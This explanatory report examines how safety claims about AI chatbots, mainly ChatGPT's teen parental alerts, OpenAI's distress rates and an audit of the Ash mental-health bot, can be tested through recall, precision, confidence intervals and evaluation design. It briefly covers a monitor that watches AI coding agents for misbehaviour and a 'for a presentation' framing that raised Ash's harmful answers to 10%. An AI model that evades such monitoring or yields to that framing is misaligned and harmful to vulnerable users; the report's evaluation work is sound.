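# Evidence for safety claims about AI services: metrics, independent evaluation and incident records

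## What a checkable safety claim looks like

A safety claim is a company's public statement that its AI service behaves safely or that one of the service's safety features works. Chatbot companies make many such claims about the safety of young users. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, lists voluntary safeguards for minors at OpenAI, Google, Meta, Snap and Character.AI, including age prediction, parental controls and filters on sexual content. The commission found little information on how these safeguards work or how effective they are, and a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots.

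Evidence for a safety claim can come from the provider's test scores and counts of real conversations, from outside testers and auditors, from studies of what happened to users, and from records of failures and repairs. None of this helps much if the claim is vague, because nobody can say which observations would count against it.

A promise to parents illustrates the difficulty. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a version of its chatbot ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promises that parents who link their account to their child's will receive "safety notifications in limited high-risk situations". These alerts predate the teen version. *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish edition of the OpenAI post that launched parental controls, describes how they work. Software detects a possible sign of self-harm, and a small team of trained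 people reviews the situation. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert. OpenAI tells the parent what kind of concern arose but does not share the conversation.

### The model and the service

A model is the trained AI system that turns text into a reply. A service is the model together with the instructions, filters, account settings, alerts and interface that shape what the user meets. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing group within the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October 2026. The report describes the teen version as a set of settings, prompts, interface features and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories such as "possible self-harm"), "not a separate app or model". ChatGPT turns these on for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to teenagers.

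The parental alert depends mostly on parts of the service other than the model that writes the replies. A detector has to flag the message, a reviewer has to confirm the concern, the parent's and teenager's accounts have to be linked, and the notification has to reach the right adult. How well ChatGPT answers a suicidal teenager therefore doesn't show whether the parent was alerted, or vice versa.

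Developers often test the model by itself. OpenAI states in the safety documentation for one of its releases that its evaluations run "on the model without system-level safeguards". It built the test set around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing this way is sensible during development because a filter can hide a weakness that returns wherever the model runs without it, such as through the API, the interface developers use to send text directly to a model. But the resulting score does not establish how safe the service is. The service may do better than the model because a filter stops the bad answer, or worse because a long conversation, a stored memory or a wrong guess at the user's age changes what the model receives and which rules apply.

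In August 2026 OpenAI added tests against its standards for under-18 users, with difficult examples from real use on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. The tests measure how the model responds, so even a perfect result would provide no evidence about the parental alert.

### Behaviour, features and process

Some safety claims concern what a chatbot writes or refuses to write. OpenAI's standard for teenagers' accounts rules out romantic talk, attempts to make a teenager emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and any suggestion that ChatGPT has feelings. A single transcript would refute a claim that ChatGPT never does these things on a teen account. Chatbots vary their answers even to identical messages, so "never" is hard to guarantee, and "rarely" is meaningful only if the claim gives a rate and defines the set of conversations it covers. OpenAI also describes its safeguards as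 "designed to reduce exposure" to harmful content, which is strictly a statement of intent. The claim that they do reduce exposure would fail if testers sent the same messages with the safeguards on and off and found no difference.

Qualifications make a claim about a feature, such as "we alert parents", harder to test, even though an alert either arrives or does not. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as it stood on 30 November 2026, ChatGPT "may" notify a parent in limited situations, and notifications "may not identify every concern". One missed alert therefore does not refute the claim. To refute it, a critic would need to show that the service falls short of a promised success rate, or that it never sends alerts for a whole class of accounts covered by the promise. When the Youth AI Safety Institute reported receiving no alerts on more than a dozen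 newly linked accounts, OpenAI replied that much of the testing took place before the accounts had finished linking.

In the Axios article *Not safe for kids*, Fried (2026) traces part of that dispute to different ideas of what the safeguards are for. ChatGPT's Study Hours are scheduled times when new chats open in a tutoring mode. The testers counted it as a failure that a teenager could leave that mode, while OpenAI said it had allowed this on purpose. More testing cannot resolve this kind of disagreement, so the company has to say beforehand what would count as success.

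Claims about process concern how a company made or reviewed its product. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports one such claim, that a network of more than 90 physicians in 30 countries would give advice on mental health and help evaluate the models. OpenAI later named a Council on Well-Being and AI as a further source of expertise. Records or testimony could refute such a claim by showing that the experts never saw the feature, or saw a different version of it. Even a true process claim is little evidence of performance, because a product can be rated badly after experts were consulted on it. In September 2025 OpenAI named Common Sense Media among the groups that had informed its parental controls, and quoted the organisation's Robbie Torney calling them "a good starting point". About a year later Common Sense Media's own institute rated ChatGPT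 an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

### Counting what an alert catches and misses

An invented example can introduce the few terms needed to discuss claims about alerts. Suppose 10,000 teenagers have linked accounts during one month, and 100 of them write something a careful clinician would call a serious concern.

| | Serious concern | No serious concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent | 60 | 30 | 90 |
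| No alert | 40 | 9,870 | 9,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 40 teenagers in serious trouble whose parents got no alert are missed cases, and the 30 alerts sent without a serious concern are false alarms. Recall is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 60 out of 90, or about 67%. Changing the denominator can make a poor result look good. This system made the right decision on 9,930 of 10,000 accounts, so its owner could truthfully advertise 99.3% accuracy, but a system that never sent an alert would be 99% accurate.

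Precision also depends on how common the problem is. If only 10 of the 10,000 teenagers were in serious trouble and the detector worked just as well as before, it would catch 6 of them and raise about 30 false alarms, so precision would drop to roughly 17%.

A count with no denominator is even weaker evidence. Responding to criticism of how often ChatGPT refers teenagers to crisis services, OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data showed an increase in the hotline resources displayed to under-18 users. That increase could come from better detection, but it could equally come from more teenage users, more distress among them, or a looser trigger for displaying the resources. It also doesn't show what share of the teenagers who needed a hotline saw one.

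Precision is much easier for a provider to measure than recall, because the provider has every alert on file and can have someone reread them. Measuring recall requires a search for cases that the system missed. In the invented example, a random sample of 1,000 accounts without alerts would contain about four missed cases, too few for a firm estimate. The provider would need either a far larger sample or one weighted toward conversations that fell just short of triggering an alert, with the estimate corrected for that weighting.

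When people review the software's flags, the software's recall can overstate how many cases parents hear about. Suppose the software flags 80 of the 100 true cases and reviewers forward 60 of those 80 to parents. The software's recall is 80%, but parents hear about 60% of the true cases, and only the second figure is relevant to the promise made to them.

### The promise rewritten

To be checkable, the parental-alert promise first has to specify which signs trigger an alert. The November help page lists serious self-harm concerns, behaviours that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern, and the permanent closure of an account over conversations about violence. An outsider cannot tell from these categories whether a teenager who describes a week of skipped meals should set off an alert. Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for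 Teens* reports that when the outlet asked which conversations about eating disorders would qualify, OpenAI answered only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could lead to an alert. Written criteria with a few worked examples would help considerably. A fair objection is that teenagers could learn from them what to avoid typing, but the company could keep the detector's exact thresholds private.

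The promise covers only teenagers who have accepted a link with a parent, and either side can undo the link at any time. Alerts may take up to a few hours to become available after linking. Alerts about disordered eating cover ordinary chats but not Work and Codex, ChatGPT's modes for longer tasks and programming. *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, a commentary by Torney and Radesky that Common Sense Media's institute published on launch day, lists the number of families with linked accounts among its open questions. The alerts' reach depends heavily on that number. If one teenager in twenty had a linked account and the alerts caught 90% of true cases in that group, they would reach under 5% of all teenagers in serious trouble, assuming such trouble is equally common among teenagers with and without linked accounts.

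The claim also needs a version and a date. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed alerts for self-harm and for bans over violence, but did not mention disordered eating or a delay after linking. A tester who got no alert about an eating disorder that day would not have refuted any claim on the page, though the same test would have been fair in November. The models also change. OpenAI reported its new under-18 tests for GPT-5.6 in August, and by 7 October it had published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the safety documentation for an update to the next generation.

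A checkable claim also gives both the share of true cases caught and the number of false alerts, because a provider can nearly always improve one by worsening the other. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it might sometimes raise an alarm when there is no real danger, and said it preferred this to staying silent. Many parents would agree, but without figures they cannot know whether the company accepts one false alarm for every ten real ones or ten for every real one, or how many cases it still misses.

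An OpenAI representative said that the company had committed to sending notifications in under an hour once accounts are linked, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). This time limit is the most checkable part of the promise, although the help page did not include it in November. It is still unclear whether the hour starts when the teenager sends the message, when the software flags it or when the reviewer makes a decision. Time spent waiting for review would count only in the first two cases. Josh Golin, a children's advocate whom Engadget interviewed, asked for figures that would reveal such a delay: how many chats the company flags and reviews each day, how many people do the work, and how long they spend on each chat.

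Finally, someone must have checked the claim. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, complains that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement, since Common Sense Media tests ChatGPT on its own initiative. But a tester with an ordinary account cannot count missed cases among real users. Only the provider, or someone it gives access to, can do that, even though companies are already expected under American consumer law to have evidence for what they advertise.

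With the invented numbers from above, the whole promise might read:

> In November 2026, 10,000 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 used ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode with an account linked to a parent's for at least a day. Outside clinicians read a weighted sample of conversations without knowing which had led to alerts. They estimated that 100 of these teenagers showed a serious self-harm concern under our published criteria. We alerted the parents of 60 of those 100, and the parents of 30 other teenagers. Half the alerts went out within 40 minutes of the teenager's message, and 95% within three hours.

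This version is more useful than the original because a second team could repeat the count and get a different answer. A parent might well find 60% alarming, and would be right to want better. A full version would also include a margin of error.

### The safety case

Safety engineers connect a claim to its evidence in a standard form called a safety case. It contains a claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting, the evidence, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim. British regulators required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and engineers also use them for railways, nuclear plants and military equipment. For the parental alert, the top claim might be that parents of linked teenagers learn of most serious self-harm concerns within an hour. That claim would depend on four narrower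 ones, each needing its own evidence: that the detector flags most true cases, that reviewers rarely dismiss a real one, that they keep up with the queue at night and on weekends, and that messages reach a working phone number. A model's test score would support none of the four, though the advice of 90 physicians might support the choice of warning signs. The form does not guarantee honesty. After a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and killed all 14 people aboard, an official review found that the people who compiled its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed dangers that a real search would have found.

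## Rates measured in real conversations

A provider can estimate, across all of its service's conversations, the share of real users, conversations or messages in which something occurs. This estimate, called a live-traffic rate, can describe the service as people actually use it. But a program usually has to find the relevant conversations first, and when these are very rare, the conversations it flags by mistake can outnumber the real cases.

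### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for three kinds of distress among ChatGPT users. It also estimates how much undesired responses had fallen since the GPT-5 version released on 15 August.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
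| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% |

The share of users is higher than the share of messages because one message in a week puts a user in the count. The two suicide figures are also defined differently. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. Some users appear in more than one row.

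ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people: 560,000 a week with signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. A yearly count would be higher, by an amount that depends on how many of the same people are counted each week. Platformer also cites a survey in which 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That figure is not comparable with OpenAI's 0.15%, because the survey covers a whole year and asks about thoughts, whereas OpenAI counted what people typed to a chatbot in a week. The rate also does not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's distress better or worse.

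The falls of 65% to 80% are harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish the starting level. If 10% of responses to suicidal users had been undesired in August, a 65% fall would leave 3.5%, compared with 0.35% if the starting level had been 1%. With 1.2 million such users a week and one relevant response each, those rates would mean 42,000 and 4,200 undesired responses a week, respectively.

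OpenAI counts a response as "undesired" if it does not fully comply with the company's written guides to sensitive conversations, so the category could include anything from a clumsy reply to a dangerous one. Clinicians who rated responses for the company agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI did not report how many conversations it sampled, how it chose them, or the margin of error. It also did not report the recall or false-alarm rate of the detector that found the conversations. It warned that the estimates "may change materially" and that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the results.

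### The arithmetic of rare events

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its problem to screening for a disease so rare that even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The effect is large at ChatGPT's scale. Suppose that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users really show signs of suicidal planning. OpenAI has not published the detector's recall or its false-alarm rate, which is the share of all other users it flags by mistake, so this example assumes a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

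- There are 1.2 million true cases (0.15% of 800 million).
- The detector catches 1.08 million of them and misses 120,000.
- It also flags about 0.8 million of the other 798.8 million users.

The detector flags about 1.88 million people, and only 57% of them are true cases. A company that published the share of users flagged would report 0.23%, although the true rate is 0.15%.

A detector with a much lower error rate per message can still have a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per person over a week. If it reads messages one at a time and wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, a person who sends 100 messages a week has about a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake.

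The general relation is:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn this around to recover the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

OpenAI calls its 0.15% an estimate but doesn't say whether it made such a correction or reported the share its system flagged. The table shows how much the correction matters under four sets of invented error rates.

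| Assumed recall | Assumed false-alarm rate | Share flagged, if 0.15% of users are true cases | True share, if the detector flagged 0.15% of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.06% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.14% | 0.16% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.17% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.28% |

If 0.15% is the uncorrected share, the true number of people in the last column ranges from about 450,000 to 2.2 million a week. With a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, every flag could be false. The program could also realistically miss a large share of real cases. OpenAI has acknowledged that a classifier it uses to block harmful content sometimes lets such content through, usually because it rates the content as less severe than it is. That classifier may not be the program that produced these rates.

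The reported falls may be more reliable than the reported levels. If the detector makes the same mistakes before and after a model update, some of them cancel out in the comparison. They don't cancel out when the detector and the chatbot miss the same things. ChatGPT probably also answers badly when a user drops a veiled hint that the detector misses, and that conversation would be missing from the counts both before and after the update. OpenAI uses the same written guides to train the model and to measure it, which makes this overlap more likely.

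### Twenty thousand conversations with Ash

Slingshot AI, which runs a much smaller service, has published many of the details missing from OpenAI's figures. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of real conversations with Ash, the company's mental-health chatbot.

Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The model that writes the replies should direct a user at risk to crisis resources, such as the American crisis line 988. Separately, a safety classifier reads the user's messages without seeing the model's replies. Its first stage flags messages broadly, and a slower language model then checks the flagged messages. If that model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. The audit counted a failure when a conversation contained suicide or self-harm risk and neither safeguard gave the user crisis resources.

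The researchers randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An automated judge, a language model given written criteria, checked every conversation for risk four times. The researchers had refined these criteria by comparing the judge's results with the decisions of clinical psychologists. Two licensed psychologists then read the flagged conversations that the safety classifier had missed, and a third settled any disagreement.

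| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Judge's readings needed for a flag | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Conversations the judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to the psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Psychologists confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Model had given crisis resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
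| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without signs of suicidal intent. In one, the user's last message was only "SH", which the psychologists took as a possible reference to self-harm. In another, Ash persuaded the user to promise to contact a person but gave no hotline number. In the third, Ash talked a user through an urge to self-harm, again without giving a number, and the user later left grateful feedback. Stamatis and colleagues call these edge cases, which seems fair, although the "SH" message could have come from someone in serious trouble.

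Three failures are 0.015% of all 20,000 conversations and 0.38% of the 800 that the judge flagged. Neither denominator is ideal for judging how Ash treats people at risk, because most of the 20,000 conversations contained no risk and the psychologists found none in 264 of the flagged ones. Excluding those 264 leaves 536 conversations and a failure rate of about 0.56%, assuming that the 456 caught by both programs all involved real risk.

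The audit also suggests what each safeguard contributes. The classifier missed 80 of those 536 conversations, or about 15%, and the model gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80. Testing the model alone or counting banners could not have shown how often the model gave resources when the classifier missed a conversation.

#### The comparison with test sets

Ash did much worse on published test sets than in real conversations. Stamatis and colleagues report rates between 0.4% and 11.27% on suicide and self-harm questions, and conclude that simulated tests may not accurately show how a service performs in use. That conclusion is plausible, but the gap between 11.27% on a test set and 0.015% in real conversations is weak evidence for it.

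Ash responded directly in 11.27% of its answers to 30 questions about suicide, each asked 100 times. Some of the questions ask for dangerous details, but two ask for advice about suicidal thoughts, and Ash answered those directly at least 90% of the time. More than half of the direct answers were to these two questions, where a direct answer is hardly a failure.

The 0.4% is closer to a failure rate, since it is the share of harmful answers to ten prompts about self-harm and suicide. It rose to 10% when the testers added that the material was for a presentation. But most real conversations did not concern self-harm or suicide, and the testers ran the model without the classifier. Most importantly, the audit checked only whether crisis resources appeared, so it would have counted a conversation as a success even if Ash had written something harmful alongside a hotline number.

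#### Who and what the audit left out

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has an obvious interest in a low number. An ethics board at New York University approved the study, and the paper describes its method in enough detail for others to criticise it, but nobody outside the team has repeated the count. All the users had agreed to let researchers use their transcripts, and people who refuse may differ, perhaps because they have more to hide or are more distressed. The authors note that results could also differ in groups such as people with acute psychosis or those recently discharged from psychiatric care.

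The larger problem is that the psychologists read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed, so they never saw cases that both programs missed. Both programs look for the same kind of language, so they probably miss some of the same cases. Stamatis and colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound on the true failure rate.

The judge's instructions make such misses more likely. They emphasise that false alarms harm users, and they exclude self-harm urges that the user is actively resisting and has ways of coping with, as well as hopelessness without any sign that the user sees death as the answer. These rules are reasonable for deciding when to interrupt someone with a crisis message, but a looser rule would be better for an audit meant to find missed cases, since the psychologists can discard false alarms afterwards.

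In December the rule changed to require flags in three of the judge's four readings instead of one, so far fewer conversations went to the psychologists. If only one or two readings had flagged the September failures, the psychologists would not have seen them under the December rule. The drop from three failures to none is therefore not good evidence that Ash improved.

### How much three failures can establish

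Another random sample of 20,000 conversations might have contained one failure or seven instead of three. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Its lower end is the rate at which a sample of this size would contain three or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. These ends correspond to 0.62 and 8.77 expected failures per 20,000 conversations, or rates of about 0.003% and 0.044%. In a million conversations, that is about 30 to 440 failures.

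A measured rate of zero also needs a confidence interval. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures involving suicide risk and report the rate as 0%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). Zero failures in 20,000 conversations therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 0.015%, or 150 in a million.

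These intervals account only for random sampling error. They apply to failures that the judge would flag, so the true rate could be well above 0.044% if many cases got past both programs.

The three known failures are only a lower limit on the total. Psychologists could set an upper limit by reading a random sample of the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. If they read 1,000 and found no failures, the failure rate in the unflagged group could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, which would mean up to 58 failures in addition to the three already known. Reading 5,000 and finding none would lower that limit to about 12. This is a lot of reading for a null result, but even the smaller sample would provide the missing upper limit.

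Drawing more of the sample from doubtful conversations, such as those from December that the judge flagged in one or two of its readings, would save effort, as it would for parental alerts. Some of the sample must still come from conversations that neither program flagged, because any veiled message that both programs missed would be among them.

### OpenAI's reporting since October 2025

Platformer hoped that OpenAI would release updated data within six months to a year, to show whether its changes had reduced the harms it was tracking. OpenAI does not seem to have repeated the count for its whole user base. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) puts the number of weekly users above 900 million but contains no new rates of distress. If 0.15% of users still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would now be 1.35 million people a week, but an updated count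 would be needed to know whether the share has changed.

The series also lacks an early baseline. When some users were being drawn into long delusional conversations, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

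Since then, OpenAI has mostly published the direction of change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports results from A/B tests, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. This is a better design than comparing August with October, because both groups use the service at the same time. The early results for GPT-5.1 Instant showed a slight improvement on mental health, no change on self-harm and a possible worsening on emotional reliance. The error bars were wide because, according to OpenAI, bad responses are extremely rare and the tests were relatively small.

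Such a test would have to be very large, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a million users get the new model for a week. At 0.15%, about 1,500 of them would show signs of suicidal planning, and if 2% of those received a bad response, there would be 30 cases. The 95% interval around 30 runs from about 20 to 43. If the new model made bad responses a third more common, there would be about 40 cases, and the company could not distinguish that increase from chance.

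OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety documentation for its August update, reports that the model's self-harm score fell in tests with simulated users, but that experiments with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses. Without the number of cases or an uncertainty interval, readers cannot know whether the experiments could have detected an increase. OpenAI promised to investigate the disparity between its tests and its live measurements, as it had in March in the documentation for GPT-5.3 Instant.

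#### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has also developed a way to estimate rates before it releases a model, which it first piloted for the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It takes real conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write its own version of the last reply. Software then labels the new replies. OpenAI estimated that about 0.047% of them would violate its harassment policy.

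In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the corresponding figure is 0.056%. The increase may not be meaningful, since the two estimates used conversations from different periods with different models. The method also leaves out safeguards outside the model, so OpenAI expects the rates in the live service to be lower. A replay cannot show how a conversation might have gone if the new model had written every reply, because it writes only the last one.

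Even so, the replay estimates, unlike the October rates, were checked against real replies. OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking using the same model and compared the results with the original replies. The results differed, and the company acknowledges "significant biases" in some of its estimates.

In the same document, OpenAI published recall figures for a different program, which watches AI coding agents inside the company. Its recall was 97.6% on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as serious misbehaviour and 69% on 63 borderline transcripts. Such small sets cannot reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has noticed yet, but they show how much recall can drop when cases are less clear. The same two figures for the detector of suicidal planning would make the 0.15% far more informative.

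### What to publish with a rate

A rate needs a definition precise enough for a second team to apply. The phrase "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent", for example, leaves open whether a joke, a novelist's question or an attempt ten years ago counts. The definition should also specify whether the company counts users, conversations or messages, and over what period.

Readers also need to know which conversations could be sampled. Leaving out some languages, age groups or kinds of account could change the rate considerably. For ChatGPT, a separate rate for teenagers would be especially useful, because the parental alerts apply only to them.

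The detector's recall and false-alarm rate should come from conversations that clinicians have labelled, including a sample that the detector did not flag. This raises a privacy problem, since people would have to read intimate conversations that no program had flagged as worrying. Slingshot AI removed identifying details and asked users for permission, but the resulting sample may not represent everyone. A provider could partly address this by publishing how the users who agreed compare with the rest on things it already records, such as age group, amount of use and how often its detector flags them.

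The interval around a measured rate should reflect both the sample size and the uncertainty about the detector. At ChatGPT's scale, the sample can be so large that sampling error hardly matters and almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the detector. An interval based only on sample size would then be very narrow because it left out most of the uncertainty.

Finally, the provider has to keep publishing figures that can be compared over time. OpenAI warned in October 2025 that future measurements might not be directly comparable, because its definitions and tools would change. Improving them is sensible, and the company could preserve the comparison by applying both the old and new methods to the same week of conversations. It already maintains a continuing series on ordinary use (*How ChatGPT adoption has expanded*, 2026). Suppose the old definition of suicidal planning gives 0.15%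 and a broader new one gives 0.21% for the same week. If the new definition gives 0.18% a year later, the rate has fallen by a seventh, but a reader who had only the published figures of 0.15% and 0.18% would conclude that it had risen.

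## Test scores published by the provider

Dangerous conversations are rare in ordinary use, so providers also test their models on fixed sets of difficult conversations, usually before release. These tests are called offline evaluations. OpenAI published scores from them in October 2025, alongside its live-traffic rates. The scores showed larger improvements for psychosis and mania and for emotional reliance than OpenAI's other evidence for the same update did, but not for suicide and self-harm.

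### How a company builds a test

The company first needs conversations, which it can take from real use after removing identifying details, or invent. Real conversations contain users' vague hints and digressions, while invented ones can cover situations too rare to find easily. In its documentation for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes its tests on distress as typically very long conversations in which past models have already behaved badly. The model under test then has to answer well despite that bad example.

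Next, the company writes down what counts as a good answer. It can apply one set of rules to every conversation, as OpenAI does when it measures the share of answers that do not break its content policy. It can also write separate criteria for each conversation, as OpenAI did for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations built with 262 physicians, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). If a user mentions saving up pills, a hypothetical list of criteria might award five points for asking about immediate danger and three for giving a crisis number, and subtract eight for discussing doses. Such a list captures more of an answer's quality, but earning 80% of the points does not mean that 80% of the answers were safe.

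Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most companies have an automated judge check each new answer against the criteria. A company can estimate how often the judge is wrong by having experts grade a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### Three measurements of one update

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with its 3 October replacement. Automated judges scored both. The accompanying announcement gives rounded scores for three subjects, each from a test of more than 1,000 conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92% on mental health (mainly psychosis and mania), from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance.

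These scores are easier to compare with OpenAI's other results when expressed as percentage reductions in failures. On mental health, for example, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, an 89% reduction.

| | Failures on the automated test | Fall on the automated test | Estimated fall in real conversations | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% | 39% (n = 677) |
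| Suicide and self-harm | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% | 52% (n = 630) |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) |

All three methods showed an improvement, but its size and the area where it was greatest differed between methods. The clinicians saw the largest fall on suicide and self-harm, where the automated test showed the smallest.

The results differ partly because the clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, an older model, while the other two columns compare it with the August version of GPT-5. If GPT-4o handled emotional reliance better than the August model did, the improvement over GPT-4o would be smaller. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4o's scores on the automated tests, which would have shown whether it did better than the August model.

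The conversations also differed. The automated tests used conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad answers, and the live estimate used conversations that OpenAI's software found in recent traffic. The clinicians read "challenging" conversations, but OpenAI did not explain how it chose them or whether they overlapped with those in the automated tests.

The clinicians' samples were fairly small. Their sizes add up to 1,814, which matches the "more than 1,800 model responses" that OpenAI says the clinicians reviewed, so each *n* probably counts answers from all the models compared. If two models each gave half of the 677 mental-health answers, and clinicians found 40% of GPT-4o's answers undesired, the 95% confidence interval around a 39% fall in undesired answers would run from about 23% to 51%. If they found only 10% undesired, the interval would run from a slight increase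 to a 64% fall. OpenAI published neither the starting rates nor the intervals.

### Tests built from failures

OpenAI has good reason to choose hard cases, because bad answers are so rare in ordinary conversations that a modest sample cannot show whether they have become rarer. On a harder test, a drop from 300 bad answers to 150 would be clear. Hard cases also leave room for scores to improve after models become almost perfect on easier tests. However, OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A score of 92% therefore does not mean that 8% of users in a mental-health crisis get a bad answer.

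OpenAI chose test conversations that expose weaknesses in its existing models, so a new model has an advantage in the comparison even if it is no better overall.

An invented example shows how large the advantage can be. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, and its old model answers 1,000 of them badly half the time. One run produces 500 bad answers, and the company turns those 500 conversations into a test. On a second run, the old model fails about 250 of them and scores 50%. The new model also answers 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations badly half the time, but these are spread evenly over the whole collection. Only about 50 of them are in the test, so the new model fails about 25 and scores 95%. Failures on the test have fallen by 90%, although users are no safer.

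This is an extreme case, since successive models from one company probably share many weaknesses. Selection also can't fully explain OpenAI's results, because the estimates from real conversations fell substantially too. But it may well have inflated the scores. On the two tests OpenAI created for this update, mental health and emotional reliance, failures fell by roughly 90% or more. On the addendum's two existing self-harm tests, one about users' intent and one about requests for instructions, failures fell by only 47% and 44%. The larger gains on the new tests could partly be real, since OpenAI had also trained the model specifically to handle distress better.

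A company can avoid this advantage by choosing conversations based on what the user wrote, regardless of how the old model answered. Alternatively, it can collect the new model's failures as well and run both models on the combined set.

#### When the scores changed

About two weeks later, OpenAI again published scores for the same two versions, this time in its GPT-5.1 documentation. The August model's score on emotional reliance had changed from 51% to 69%. On self-harm intent, the August model had first scored 87% and the October model 93%, but now both scored 89%, so the improvement had disappeared. OpenAI had warned that its new tests might change, but it did not explain these differences.

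The new model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did worse than the October model on the two new tests. The failure rate rose from 5.6% to 11.7% on mental health and from 1.4% to 5.5% on emotional reliance. The October scores therefore apply to one version of the model, which OpenAI replaced within weeks.

The choice of test conversations can change which model scores higher. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the documentation for a voice model released in July, reports two tests of emotional reliance. On recordings from real users, the new model scored 82% and its predecessor 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant. On invented requests, the new model scored 91% and its predecessor 72%. OpenAI's plausible explanation is that the invented requests clearly violate its policies, while real users are more ambiguous, have longer histories with the chatbot and push it persistently. A company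 that published only the test with invented requests would report a large improvement that may not carry over to its users.

### Judges and experts

Automated judges make mistakes, and sometimes a company notices only because a score looks wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation reports that the model scored 87% on hateful content, down from 94% for its predecessor. The company investigated and found that the low score came from requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. A company has less reason to investigate a surprisingly good score, so experts should check a random sample of verdicts, including those behind good results.

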